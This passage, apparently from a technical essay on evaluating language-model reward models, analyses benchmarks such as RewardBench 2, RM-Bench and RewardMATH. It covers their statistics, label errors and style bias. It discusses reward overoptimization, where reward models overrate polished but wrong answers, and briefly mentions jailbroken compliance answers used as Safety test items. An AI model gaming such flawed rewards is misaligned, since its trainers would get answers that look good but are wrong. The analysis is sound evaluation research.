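Small differences also matter when developers use the benchmark to choose training settings. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model for one, two and three passes over the same data, and it scored 37.5%, 41.2% and 31.9% on Precise Instruction Following. (The table's column headings are out of order, but a matching row elsewhere in the paper identifies the domain.) The largest difference, between two and three passes, is 15 prompts, or about 1.7 standard errors if the errors are independent, so the scores are only weak evidence that a second pass helped or a third did harm.

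Some of their other findings have much firmer support. With the same base model, one preference dataset gave 74.3% on Factuality and another gave 62.9%. The Factuality domain has 475 prompts, so the difference is nearly four standard errors.

### Per prompt and per answer

A four-candidate test scores twice as many answers as a pairwise test with the same number of prompts, and part of any advantage it has may come from the extra answers. A useful comparison would therefore test 160 four-candidate items against both 160 pairs, which use the same number of prompts, and 320 pairs, which use the same number of answers.

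On 160 pairs, the weak model (d = 0.5) beats chance by 13.8 points. Guessing has a standard error of 3.95 points, so the lead is 3.5 standard errors. On 160 four-answer items, the lead is 14.3 points and the standard error of guessing is 3.42 points, so the lead is 4.2 standard errors. Doubling the number of pairs to 320 raises the pairwise lead to 4.9 standard errors, more than on the four-answer items.

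Malik and colleagues' point about robustness has some merit when tests are compared per prompt. The gain from four-answer items comes almost entirely from smaller random variation, because guesses vary most when the chance of success is 50%. The gain nearly disappears if you use the standard error at the model's own score, as in an ordinary confidence interval. The separation is then 3.6 for 160 pairs and 3.7 for 160 four-answer items.

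A benchmark can tell a weak model from a guesser, but developers more often want to know which of two decent models is better, and the comparison gives a different result for that use. The figures below give the expected gap between two models in standard errors, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Comparison | 160 pairs (320 answers) | 160 four-answer items (640 answers) | 320 pairs (640 answers) |
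|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 against chance | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| d = 1 against d = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| d = 2 against d = 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| d = 2.5 against d = 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

For the same number of prompts, items with four candidates are always better than pairs. For the same number of answers, pairs are better for weak and middling models, the two formats are about equal at d = 2, and four candidates are slightly better above that. A model at d = 2.5 already passes 96% of pairs, so most additional pairs would only confirm that it can do easy comparisons. Adding wrong answers to an existing item gives a strong model more chances to fail, and failures distinguish strong models from each other.

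All-or-nothing scoring also discards some of the information in four-answer items, because a model that ranks the chosen response second gets the same zero as one that ranks it last. An alternative is to score each item by the share of rejected responses that the chosen one beats. For random scores, that share is equally likely to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points over 160 items. The model at d = 0.5 is then 4.7 standard errors above chance, close to the 4.9 from 320 pairs. However, this measure is pairwise accuracy again, with its 50% chance level and less headroom.

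Which comparison matters depends on whether prompts or expert checks are scarcer. Malik and colleagues wanted unpublished prompts from real users, and they cut about 3,000 candidates to 1,865 by checking and filtering. When good prompts are that hard to find, it makes sense to get as much as possible from each one. If prompts are plentiful and the main expense is having experts check every answer, 320 pairs may be the better choice, and they also cover twice as many prompts.

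### Averages over different chance levels

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so Precise Instruction Following and Ties make up a third of the average despite having only 262 of the 1,865 prompts between them. If we treat the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy, these two domains contribute about two-thirds of the average's sampling variance for the top model in the 2025 paper. That model's average of 84.1% then has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 2 points, and the runner-up, at 82.1%, is only 1.3 standard errors behind.

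The chance level for the six-domain average is below 25% because of Ties. This domain contains questions with several correct answers, and its score depends on all of them beating all the wrong ones. With seven correct answers and three wrong ones, random scores would achieve this only once in 120 attempts. If we take chance on Ties to be about zero, the chance level for the average is 20.8%.

The choice of chance level changes how to interpret the score of one deliberately bad model, which averaged 22.1% on RewardBench 2. If chance is 25%, the score is about three standard errors too low and you would conclude that the model prefers wrong answers, but a guesser might get the same score if chance is 20.8%.

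Leaving Ties out avoids this problem but produces an average that can't be compared with the published one. *Beyond Rubrics* averages only the other five domains. Doing the same with the 2025 scores changes the order of the models. LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B 80.5% to 78.4% when Ties is included, but trails it 78.5% to 79.5% when Ties is left out.

The chance level can also change when the same items are scored differently. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models as reward models, splits each four-answer item into three separate comparisons, and the model has to get all three right. A judge that guesses at random on each comparison will pass one item in eight, so the chance level is 12.5%, compared with 25% for picking the best of four answers. After correction for chance, a 40% score would be 31% under the three-comparison rule and 20% under the usual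 best-of-four rule.

The problem gets worse when an average combines benchmarks with different chance levels. Wang and colleagues rank reward models by the mean of six scores, one from RewardBench 2 and five from pairwise tests. ArmoRM is slightly ahead of Starling-RM-34B, at 62.3 to 61.9. If you correct each score for chance before averaging, using 25% for RewardBench 2 and 50% for the rest, Starling leads by 29.9 to 28.4.

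The order changes because ArmoRM's advantage comes mostly from a 21-point lead on RewardBench 2, where each point becomes 1.33 points after correction, while a point on pairs becomes 2. Because the correction treats the formats unequally, the corrected order isn't necessarily right. The ranking of these two models depends on the choice of scale, which has nothing to do with their quality.

Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, a paper on estimating when a judge's verdict is reliable, report results on four judging benchmarks side by side. They tell readers to compare scores within each column, which is safer than averaging across them. One of the four, MT-Bench-HJ, allows a tie as a third verdict, so a judge guessing evenly among the three would get 33%.

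## Why strong models can score near chance on pairs

Zephyr-7B-Gemma, a chat model that Lambert and colleagues tested as a reward model, scored 49.6% on the Chat Hard section of the original RewardBench, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The section combines two kinds of pairs. The model chose correctly on 77% of the 137 fairly ordinary comparisons, but on only 38% of the other 319 pairs, which are adversarial. In these, the rejected response is meant to fool a judge, usually by giving a good answer to a slightly different question.

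A pairwise score near 50% can have several causes. The two answers may be almost equally good, or some of the labels may be wrong. The test's designers may have made the worse answer look better, or the model may have learned the wrong thing from its training data. These causes need different remedies, and adding more rejected answers does very little to fix them.

### At chance and below chance

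A reward model well below chance tends to score the worse response higher, so its scores still give information about which response is better, unlike those of a model at chance. If it picks the better response in 31% of pairs, reversing all its choices would raise its accuracy to 69%.

Scores below 50% are rare on a whole benchmark but common on parts of one. Recombining the subset scores that Lambert and colleagues published separates the two kinds of pairs in Chat Hard:

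| Model | Ordinary pairs (137) | Adversarial pairs (319) | All of Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 91% | 71% | 76.8% |
| UltraRM-13B | 85% | 47% | 58.6% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91% | 43% | 57.2% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 77% | 38% | 49.6% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 80% | 31% | 45.8% |

Random guessing on the 319 adversarial pairs would give a score with a standard error of 2.8 points. UltraRM-13B scores about one standard error below 50% on these pairs, so it may have no signal there. Starling-RM-7B scores almost seven standard errors below 50%, which chance can't explain. Zephyr-7B-Gemma's overall score of 49.6% averages above-chance accuracy on some pairs with below-chance accuracy on others, so a different mix of pairs would have moved it well away from 50%.

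### Nearly equal answers

Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the label records one person's vote. A reward model that always picks A will agree with 55% of such votes, and no other rule can do better. Over a whole test, the highest attainable accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(p,\,1-p)\right]$$

where p is the share of people who prefer A on a given pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a score difference of only 0.2, so an excellent reward model should score the two answers almost equally.

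Collecting more votes raises this ceiling, but slowly. A label set by the majority of three votes matches the more popular answer 57% of the time, and one set by 101 votes matches it about 84% of the time. Testers can therefore check whether near-ties are lowering a good model's score by collecting more votes per pair and seeing whether the score rises.

Near-ties are common in ordinary preference data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared most pairs and rated how much better the preferred response was. They could not choose a tie, but on 22% of the pairs their votes averaged out to no preference. The researchers dropped those pairs, and also the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest votes were far apart.

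After this filtering, agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filtering kept the three most similar votes for each pair and removed the pairs that still showed disagreement. Dropping near-ties still makes sense for a test set, since picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers does users little harm. A reward model that scores at chance on such pairs may still be good.

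Scores on the older preference datasets in RewardBench may show a ceiling. Among the paper's top 20 open models, the eight highest scores on those datasets all lie between 71.4% and 75.3%, while the same eight models range from 50.7% to 76.8% on Chat Hard. Disagreement between labellers could explain the narrow range on the older datasets by limiting every model's score, although similar training data could also produce it. The scores are slightly above the 60 to 70% limit that Lambert and colleagues give for this kind of data, so that limit is only approximate.

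### Wrong labels

With a wrong label, one answer really is better and the label names the other. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of flipped labels. The model agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the observed accuracy is

$$a_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that is 90% accurate will score 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%, and a perfect model will score 75%. Every model's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so here it is halved. Random label errors therefore pull scores towards chance but don't push a good model below it. They would have to be very common to produce a near-chance score by themselves. A 90% model would score 55% only if about 44% of the labels were wrong.

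Zhou and colleagues checked the labels on 200 pairs sampled from RMB and RewardBench by asking three annotators to compare the answers, with no ties allowed. On helpfulness, the annotators agreed with the labels on 75.4% of the RMB pairs and 74.8% of the RewardBench pairs. On harmlessness, the figures were 78.0% and 89.1%. Agreement on Chat Hard was 72.4%. The sample is too small for differences of a few points to mean much.

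Annotators make mistakes too, so 75% agreement with the labels does not mean that 25% of the labels are wrong. If the labels are wrong on a share e of the pairs, the annotators are wrong on a share h, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a share (1 − e)(1 − h) + eh. Agreement of 75% could mean perfect labels and annotators who are wrong a quarter of the time, or the reverse. It could also mean that both are wrong about 15% of the time, in which case a model that picks the better answer 90% of the time would score 78%. Shared mistakes make agreement an even less reliable measure of label error, because a bias towards longer answers in both the labels and the annotators' choices can make them agree on the wrong answer.

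High model scores give a better upper limit on the rate of label errors. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues list a Chat Hard score of 91.4% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. If 27.6% of the Chat Hard labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would score only 72.4%. The true error rate is probably below 9%, unless the model had learned the test's mistakes, for example by training on similar data.

The same argument is weaker for RMB because its helpfulness labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83.8% of those labels, more than the human annotators did, but one language model may agree with another about answers that people would judge differently.

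The direct way to check labels is to have experts review the items that several good models fail by a wide margin. Automatic labels need checking too. When Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test of language-model judges, they found that their answer checker marked some correct solutions as wrong because of formatting. They had a second language model grade the solutions and discarded those on which the two checks disagreed.

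### Items in which style misleads

Some tests are designed to produce low scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models respond to content or to presentation. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For chat items, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error, such as saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement rather than superposition. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept a right one and a wrong one.

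They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper on reward modelling, describes nine pairwise comparisons per prompt, with each of the three correct versions compared to each of the three incorrect ones. In "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In "easy" comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" ones the incorrect response does. A hard chat comparison can pair a correct answer of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) with a formatted wrong answer of nearly 500.

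| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average, yet it scored below 50% in the hard setting, as did 12 others in the top 20. The top 20 averaged 46% in that setting. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, has the opposite bias and scores lowest when the correct answer is the elaborate one.

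A guesser would score 50% in all three settings, so Skywork's 46.6% isn't the result of guessing. Suppose correct content raises a response's score by 0.85 standard deviations and a more elaborate style raises it by 0.93. The bell-curve model then predicts 90%, 73% and 48% for the three settings, close to the actual scores. If this is right, the reward model does detect the errors, but its preference for elaborate answers almost exactly offsets this when the incorrect response is the more elaborate one.

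That score is an average over four domains. On the hard comparisons, Skywork scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, far below chance. Since the domains count equally, its average over chat and safety must have been about 64%.

Style can also make a test too easy, as with the human-written solutions in RewardBench's mathematics items. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) repeats another criticism of those items, that the preferred solution often boxes its final result while the rejected one puts it after an "Answer" heading.

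The RM-Bench results from 2024 no longer describe the best reward models. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own system, a language-model judge that looks up criteria and runs checks as needed. The paper gives no separate hard scores, but the Skywork model's average requires at least 78% in the hard setting, even if it got 100% in the easy and normal settings. Some recent judges have much lower averages, including Rubric-RM-8B at 80.6%, and their hard scores could be below 50%.

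### Items in which style gives no help

JudgeBench is hard for another reason, which is that the two answers in each pair come from the same model and look alike. Style does little to help or mislead, so the judge has to work out which answer is correct. To build the 350 pairs, Tan and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to each of a set of difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer.

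Judges were about as good at judging pairs as they were at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o judged only 50.9% of the pairs correctly, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing.

That description is too harsh, because the judge saw each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. A score of 50% would show no ability only if the judge's verdicts were consistent but unrelated to which answer was correct. Claude 3 Haiku's 33% doesn't necessarily mean that it preferred wrong answers, since it may often have contradicted itself. Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so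 their chance level is still 50%. The five in the paper scored between 59.4% and 64.3%.

GPT-4o scored low partly because the items came from its own inconsistent answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A judge's score on filtered items therefore depends on which model's mistakes the designers used.

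JudgeBench has also become much easier for the best systems. In an updated version of the paper, DeepSeek-R1 scores 73.1% and o3-mini scores 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. Both models were released in early 2025. Chen and colleagues report 82.1% for Skill-RM and 80.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, from March 2026, still says top reward models reach only about 64%, which was true in 2024. But two other systems in Chen and colleagues' comparison, RM-R1-32B and Rubric-RM-8B, score 56.1% and 44.4%.

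### What the training data taught

A reward model can also score near chance on sound, well-labelled items because of its training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored under 55% on Chat Hard after training on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets. They also note that models based on Llama-3-70B scored no higher than 60% when trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer dataset, but above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2. The test was the same, so near-ties and wrong labels in Chat Hard can't explain the 20-point difference.

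Wang, Bukharin and colleagues pass on the explanation that the Llama-2 result came from noisy training labels. Random noise would explain a weak preference for the better answer more readily than a preference for the worse one. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the better answer still wins three-quarters of the comparisons, and a model with enough data should learn the right order, with smaller gaps between scores.

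Systematic errors, by contrast, teach the model a bias. If labellers regularly choose the more polished answer without checking that it fits the question, the model will learn to reward polish. It will then do well on ordinary pairs, where the polished answer is usually better, and badly on Chat Hard's adversarial pairs. Starling-RM-7B shows this pattern, scoring 80% on the ordinary pairs and 31% on the adversarial ones.

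The overall scores in the HelpSteer2-Preference paper don't show whether noise or a wrong cue affected its examples. A model that scored 55% overall and 80% on the ordinary pairs would score about 44% on the adversarial pairs, slightly below chance. UltraRM-13B, whose training data included HH-RLHF, scored 47%. These figures suggest a missing signal more than a strongly reversed one, but some of both is possible.

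Rewriting both responses in each pair in the same style would show more clearly whether style caused a model's low score. If a model that scored 30% then scores well above 50%, style was lowering its score. If it rises only to 50%, it also can't detect the difference in content. Retraining the same base model on better data, as with HelpSteer2, then shows whether the training data caused the problem.

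### What extra rejected answers repair

The lower chance level with four candidates makes some abilities easier to see. If a test adds two clearly bad answers to a pair of nearly equal ones, a reward model that rejects the bad answers and guesses between the others will score 50%, twice the chance level of 25%. Guessing on the original pair also gives 50%, but there that is the chance level. The gain over chance comes entirely from rejecting the two bad answers, and the model is no better at the original comparison.

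If all four answers are nearly equal, the extra ones don't raise the best possible score further above chance. If one answer has a 55% to 45% advantage over each of the other three, 29% of people would choose it as their favourite under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several answers. The best possible score is then 4 points above chance, compared with 5 points on pairs.

Label errors can also lower a strong model's score. If the test marks the wrong answer as the chosen one on a quarter of its items, a perfect reward model can't score above 75% with any number of candidates. Errors that fall independently on individual rejected answers lower the score more as candidates are added, as in the earlier example with a 2% error rate. At a 25% error rate, a perfect model's score drops from 75% on pairs to 42% with four candidates.

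Misleading style lowers accuracy most when every rejected answer has it. A reward model that wins 28.4% of pairs, as Skywork does on RM-Bench's hard mathematics, would pass only about 9% of items with three such rejected answers, if its scores are normally distributed. That is still far below chance, which is 25% with four candidates, so the style bias would be easy to notice.

The model's preference for the misleading style would be much harder to notice if only one of the three rejected answers had that style. The model would pass at most 28.4% of the items, because to pass it must score the correct answer above that one. If it reliably scored the correct answer above the other two, it would pass close to 28%, just above the chance level of 25%. On pairs, 28% clearly shows that the model prefers the wrong answer, but with four candidates the same preference could look like guessing.

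A test with more candidates is more likely to include an answer that exposes such a bias. If one in five wrong answers has the misleading style, 20% of pairs and 49% of four-candidate items will contain at least one. To use that advantage, testers need to record which rejected answer beat the chosen one and report pairwise accuracy separately for each style.

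## Where the candidates come from and how many are correct

Extra rejected answers make a test more demanding only if they differ from each other. In the train example, a designer could use three rewordings of "3 hours 35 minutes" as the rejected answers. A reward model that gives one of them 0.6 will probably give the others close to 0.6, so a correct answer that scores 1.8 will beat all three. The item would then work like a pair, and it would leave out the tidy "2 hours 25 minutes" solution that the model overrates.

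So far the bell-curve model has treated the rejected scores as unrelated, but near-copies have strongly correlated scores. The table shows how much this affects the accuracy of a fairly good reward model (d = 1) and of one whose scores don't separate correct from incorrect candidates (d = 0).

| Rejected answers | d = 1 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 50% |
| Two, unrelated scores | 63% | 33% |
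| Three, correlation 0.9 | 70% | 42% |
| Three, correlation 0.5 | 62% | 33% |
| Three, unrelated scores | 55% | 25% |

Three near-copies (correlation 0.9) lower the good model's accuracy by 6 points compared with a pair, while adding just one unrelated wrong answer lowers it by 13. The last column shows that a reward model with no ability would pass 42% of the near-copy items, well above the nominal chance level of 25%, because it tends to score near-copies alike.

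### RewardMATH and its nine wrong solutions

RewardMATH includes nine wrong solutions for each problem. Its 483 problems come from MATH500, a standard set of 500 high-school mathematics problems, and its wrong solutions come from 14 language models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025).

Kim and colleagues distrusted the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench for two reasons. Each problem had only one wrong solution, and the human-written correct solutions looked very different from the wrong ones, which came from an unaligned GPT-4 (a version without the usual preference training). In a later paper, they found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written step-by-step solutions averaged 407.

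They also cited a finding that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind these pairs, are wrong. That error rate can't apply to the pairs themselves, because a perfect model would score only 80% if a fifth of them had randomly flipped labels, and *AceMath* describes accuracies above 95%.

The new test lowered the models' scores and changed their order. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top reward models on RewardBench, scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. The new solutions are the more likely cause. The larger number of candidates is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, because when Zhou and Li scored the same answers in both formats, the only models that swapped places were at most 1.7 points apart on pairs.

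Kim and colleagues also report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of policies optimized against the same reward models, while RewardBench's mathematics scores show almost no correlation. But RewardMATH replaced both the correct and the wrong solutions and also increased the number of wrong ones, so this result doesn't show which change helped.

### Which change helped

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, separates the changes by comparing 16 test designs on 14 reward models. The researchers first measured each model's overoptimization in best-of-N selection, meaning how much its scores rise without a matching gain in correctness. Each model picked from up to 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, and the researchers compared the rise in its scores with the change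 in the true accuracy of its picks.

They then checked how well each test design predicted the mismatch, using r², which is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. These are seven of the designs, with results for two policies:

| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1, from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
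| Human | 1, from a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1, from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3, from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9, from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The first row is RewardBench's design, and the last is close to RewardMATH's. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the original pair of solutions rather than adding more. For the first policy, replacing both solutions raises r² from 0.03 to 0.82, and adding eight more wrong solutions raises it by another 0.12. For the second policy, the increases are 0.59 and 0.20. Replacing only one solution helps much less, probably because the two still look different in ways unrelated to correctness.

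The table also supports the point about near-copies. Three versions of one wrong solution, written in RM-Bench's styles, predicted overoptimization far less accurately than one wrong solution from a randomly chosen model. On the researchers' measure of diversity, the wrong solutions from different models scored almost five times as high as the restyled ones.

That comparison is flawed because the restyled solutions all came from GPT-4o, and no test used a single GPT-4o solution as the rejected one. The source alone can matter a lot. For the first policy, r² was 0.50 with one wrong solution from Gemma2-27B and 0.68 with one from Qwen1.5-7B. Some of the weakness of the restyled solutions may therefore come from the kind of mistakes GPT-4o makes. The three styles also differ in length, which can itself distort scores.

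The sample is also small, with 14 reward models. At that size, an r² of 0.82 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.94, so the gains from increasing the number of wrong solutions from one to three and from three to nine are uncertain. The jump from 0.03 to 0.82 is much harder to attribute to chance. However, both the tests and the overoptimization measurements used MATH500 problems, and the correlation between them could be weaker on new problems.

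Testers can also turn RewardMATH back into pairs by using only one of the nine wrong solutions for each problem. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) picked that one at random. Its tool-assisted judges beat ordinary judges by a wider margin on these pairs than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so better candidate answers may make even a pairwise test better at telling judges apart.

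### How RewardBench 2 obtains its answers

Malik and colleagues faced a harder problem in RewardBench 2, because most of its questions have no answer key. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, collected with their consent through the WildChat project. They make up all the prompts in Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math and Focus. The researchers sorted them by quality and topic using classifiers and manual inspection, and checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used evaluations. The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset about when a model should decline a request, and the researchers wrote the Ties prompts themselves with help from AI models.

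They then collected answers from 20 language models. One reason to use so many is that reward models tend to rank the writing of the model they were built from slightly higher. The researchers had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and reward models built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did. If all the answers came from one family, reward models from that family might have an advantage or a handicap unrelated to their accuracy.

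The last column below is the average score of the 21 leading models in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | Answering models | Source of the wrong answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 9 | ordinary mistakes and prompted errors | 77% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 5 | ordinary failures to meet a constraint | 47% |
| Math | 183 | 8 | ordinary wrong solutions | 72% |
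| Safety | 450 | 12 | ordinary and jailbroken compliance | 92% |
| Focus | 495 | 8 | answers to altered questions | 93% |
| Ties | 102 | not applicable | made by hand with AI help | 80% |

For Factuality, the models answered each question both normally and with an instruction to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items where it disagreed with GPT-4o. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it can leave in errors that both judges miss, and it is more likely to remove items that are hard for language models to judge.

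In Precise Instruction Following, small programs called verifier functions check whether each answer follows the constraint in its prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Each item has four answers, one that follows the constraint and three that don't. All four come from the same language model, because if a weak model wrote the correct answer and a strong model wrote the others, it might not be clear which was best. The researchers also dropped constraints that made the writing much worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

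In Math, each of the eight models attempted each problem five times, giving 40 solutions per problem. The most common final answer became the provisional key, and a small Llama model checked which solutions matched it. The researchers then chose one correct and three incorrect solutions and verified every item by hand, because differences in rounding, units and wording often cause errors in automatic checks. This procedure probably leaves out the hardest problems. If most solutions shared the same wrong answer, the provisional key would be wrong, and a careful checker would have to correct or reject the item.

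For Safety, GPT-4o judged the answers against written rubrics, and the researchers again checked every item. Bad answers were hard to find because recent models declined so reliably. The pool therefore includes deliberately permissive models, and some answers came from jailbreaking (using prompts that get around a model's safety training). Each item is described as one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals highest would do very well on Safety but would be a poor guide for training a helpful assistant.

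For Focus, a language model slightly rewrites each prompt, and the answers to the rewritten versions become the rejected responses to the original. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. Its rejected responses discuss the bombings' effects on postwar diplomacy, their environmental impact, and changes in American public opinion. The researchers checked that this method worked but didn't verify each item.

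### Natural mistakes and planted ones

Math and Precise Instruction Following resemble real sampling most closely, because their wrong answers are unintended model errors. Together they have 343 prompts, or 18% of the benchmark. Including the part of Factuality with unintended errors raises the share to about 30%, and Safety adds an unknown amount. In Focus and the rest of Factuality, the errors were introduced deliberately.

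Precise Instruction Following is the domain closest to best-of-N selection because one model makes four attempts at the same prompt, although exactly one attempt is always correct. It also has the lowest scores. The two domains with the highest average scores, Focus and Safety, use altered questions and, in part, jailbroken answers.

Differences between subjects could explain that pattern, but Malik and colleagues also compared items within Factuality. Reward models found items harder when all the wrong answers were natural than when they included prompted errors. A model asked to insert a mistake may make it too obvious. In the paper's sample item about cricket, one rejected answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in Test matches, which looks like a planted error. The final Factuality set includes both kinds of item because natural errors alone would have left too few. The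 paper reports 213 natural and 269 prompted items, for a total of 482, slightly more than the 475 in the finished set.

They also compared items whose four answers came from one model with items that mixed answers from several. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. So for Factuality, whether the mistakes were natural seems to matter more than whether one model wrote all the answers.

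A drawback of natural mistakes is that models often make the same ones. In the paper's sample Math item, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The answer in all three rejected solutions is "obtuse", though no angle exceeds 90°. A reward model that accepts this error in one solution may well accept it in the others, so the item is closer to a two-candidate test than a four-candidate one. One example doesn't show how common such items are, but designers could check by counting the different final answers among each item's three wrong solutions. Requiring those answers to differ would make the test broader but less like real samples, in which common mistakes recur.

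### When several answers are correct

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. Its score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

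Here are invented scores from three reward models for some answers to the rainbow question:

| Answer | Status | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | correct | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Green | correct | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Violet | correct | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brown | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pink | wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grey | wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest correct minus highest wrong | | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
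| Highest correct minus lowest correct | | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Model A meets both conditions. Model B scores every correct answer above every wrong one but has a strong, arbitrary preference for red, so it meets only the first. Model C scores violet below brown and fails both. All three models would pass an ordinary four-candidate item with red as the chosen response and the three wrong colours as the rejected ones, so that item wouldn't reveal these differences.

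The failures may do no harm in best-of-N selection. If the samples include red, all three models return it, and the user gets a correct answer. Model C would give a wrong answer only if the sample contained brown or another overrated colour and violet were the sole correct one.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive, because it makes answers that score below the policy's average less probable. If the policy gives each of the six answers equally often, the average score under model B is 1.3, so violet, which scores 1.0, becomes less probable even though it is correct. Under model A the average is about 1.27, and all three correct answers become more probable.

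The second condition makes that kind of error less likely. Let L be the lowest score of any correct answer, s the spread between the highest and lowest correct scores, and g the gap from L down to the highest wrong score. If a share p of the policy's answers is correct, the average score is at most

$$p(L+s) + (1-p)(L-g) = L + ps - (1-p)g$$

If g is larger than s and no more than half of the answers are correct, this is below L, so every correct answer scores above average. Once most answers are correct, some correct ones may score below average. A smaller spread weakens the push towards one favourite answer, which is why Malik and colleagues want the reward for correctness to outweigh any preference between correct answers.

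A reward model that scores well on other domains may not score well on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scores 96.6% on Focus but 67.4% on Ties, while a 70B reward model that the researchers trained scores 86.5% on Focus and 88.3% on Ties.

### How good the answers are

Labeling answers correct or incorrect doesn't show how good or bad each one is. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that the quality of the chosen and rejected answers affects how well a test predicts later results, and that the best choice of answers for the test differs between best-of-N selection and PPO.

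They needed a known truth for their experiment, so they replaced human judgment with a reward model. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn supplied the gold reward, the score treated as the truth, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the improvement from optimizing the policy for the gold reward was lost when they optimized it for the substitute instead. They then checked how closely this loss followed the substitute's accuracy on different test sets.

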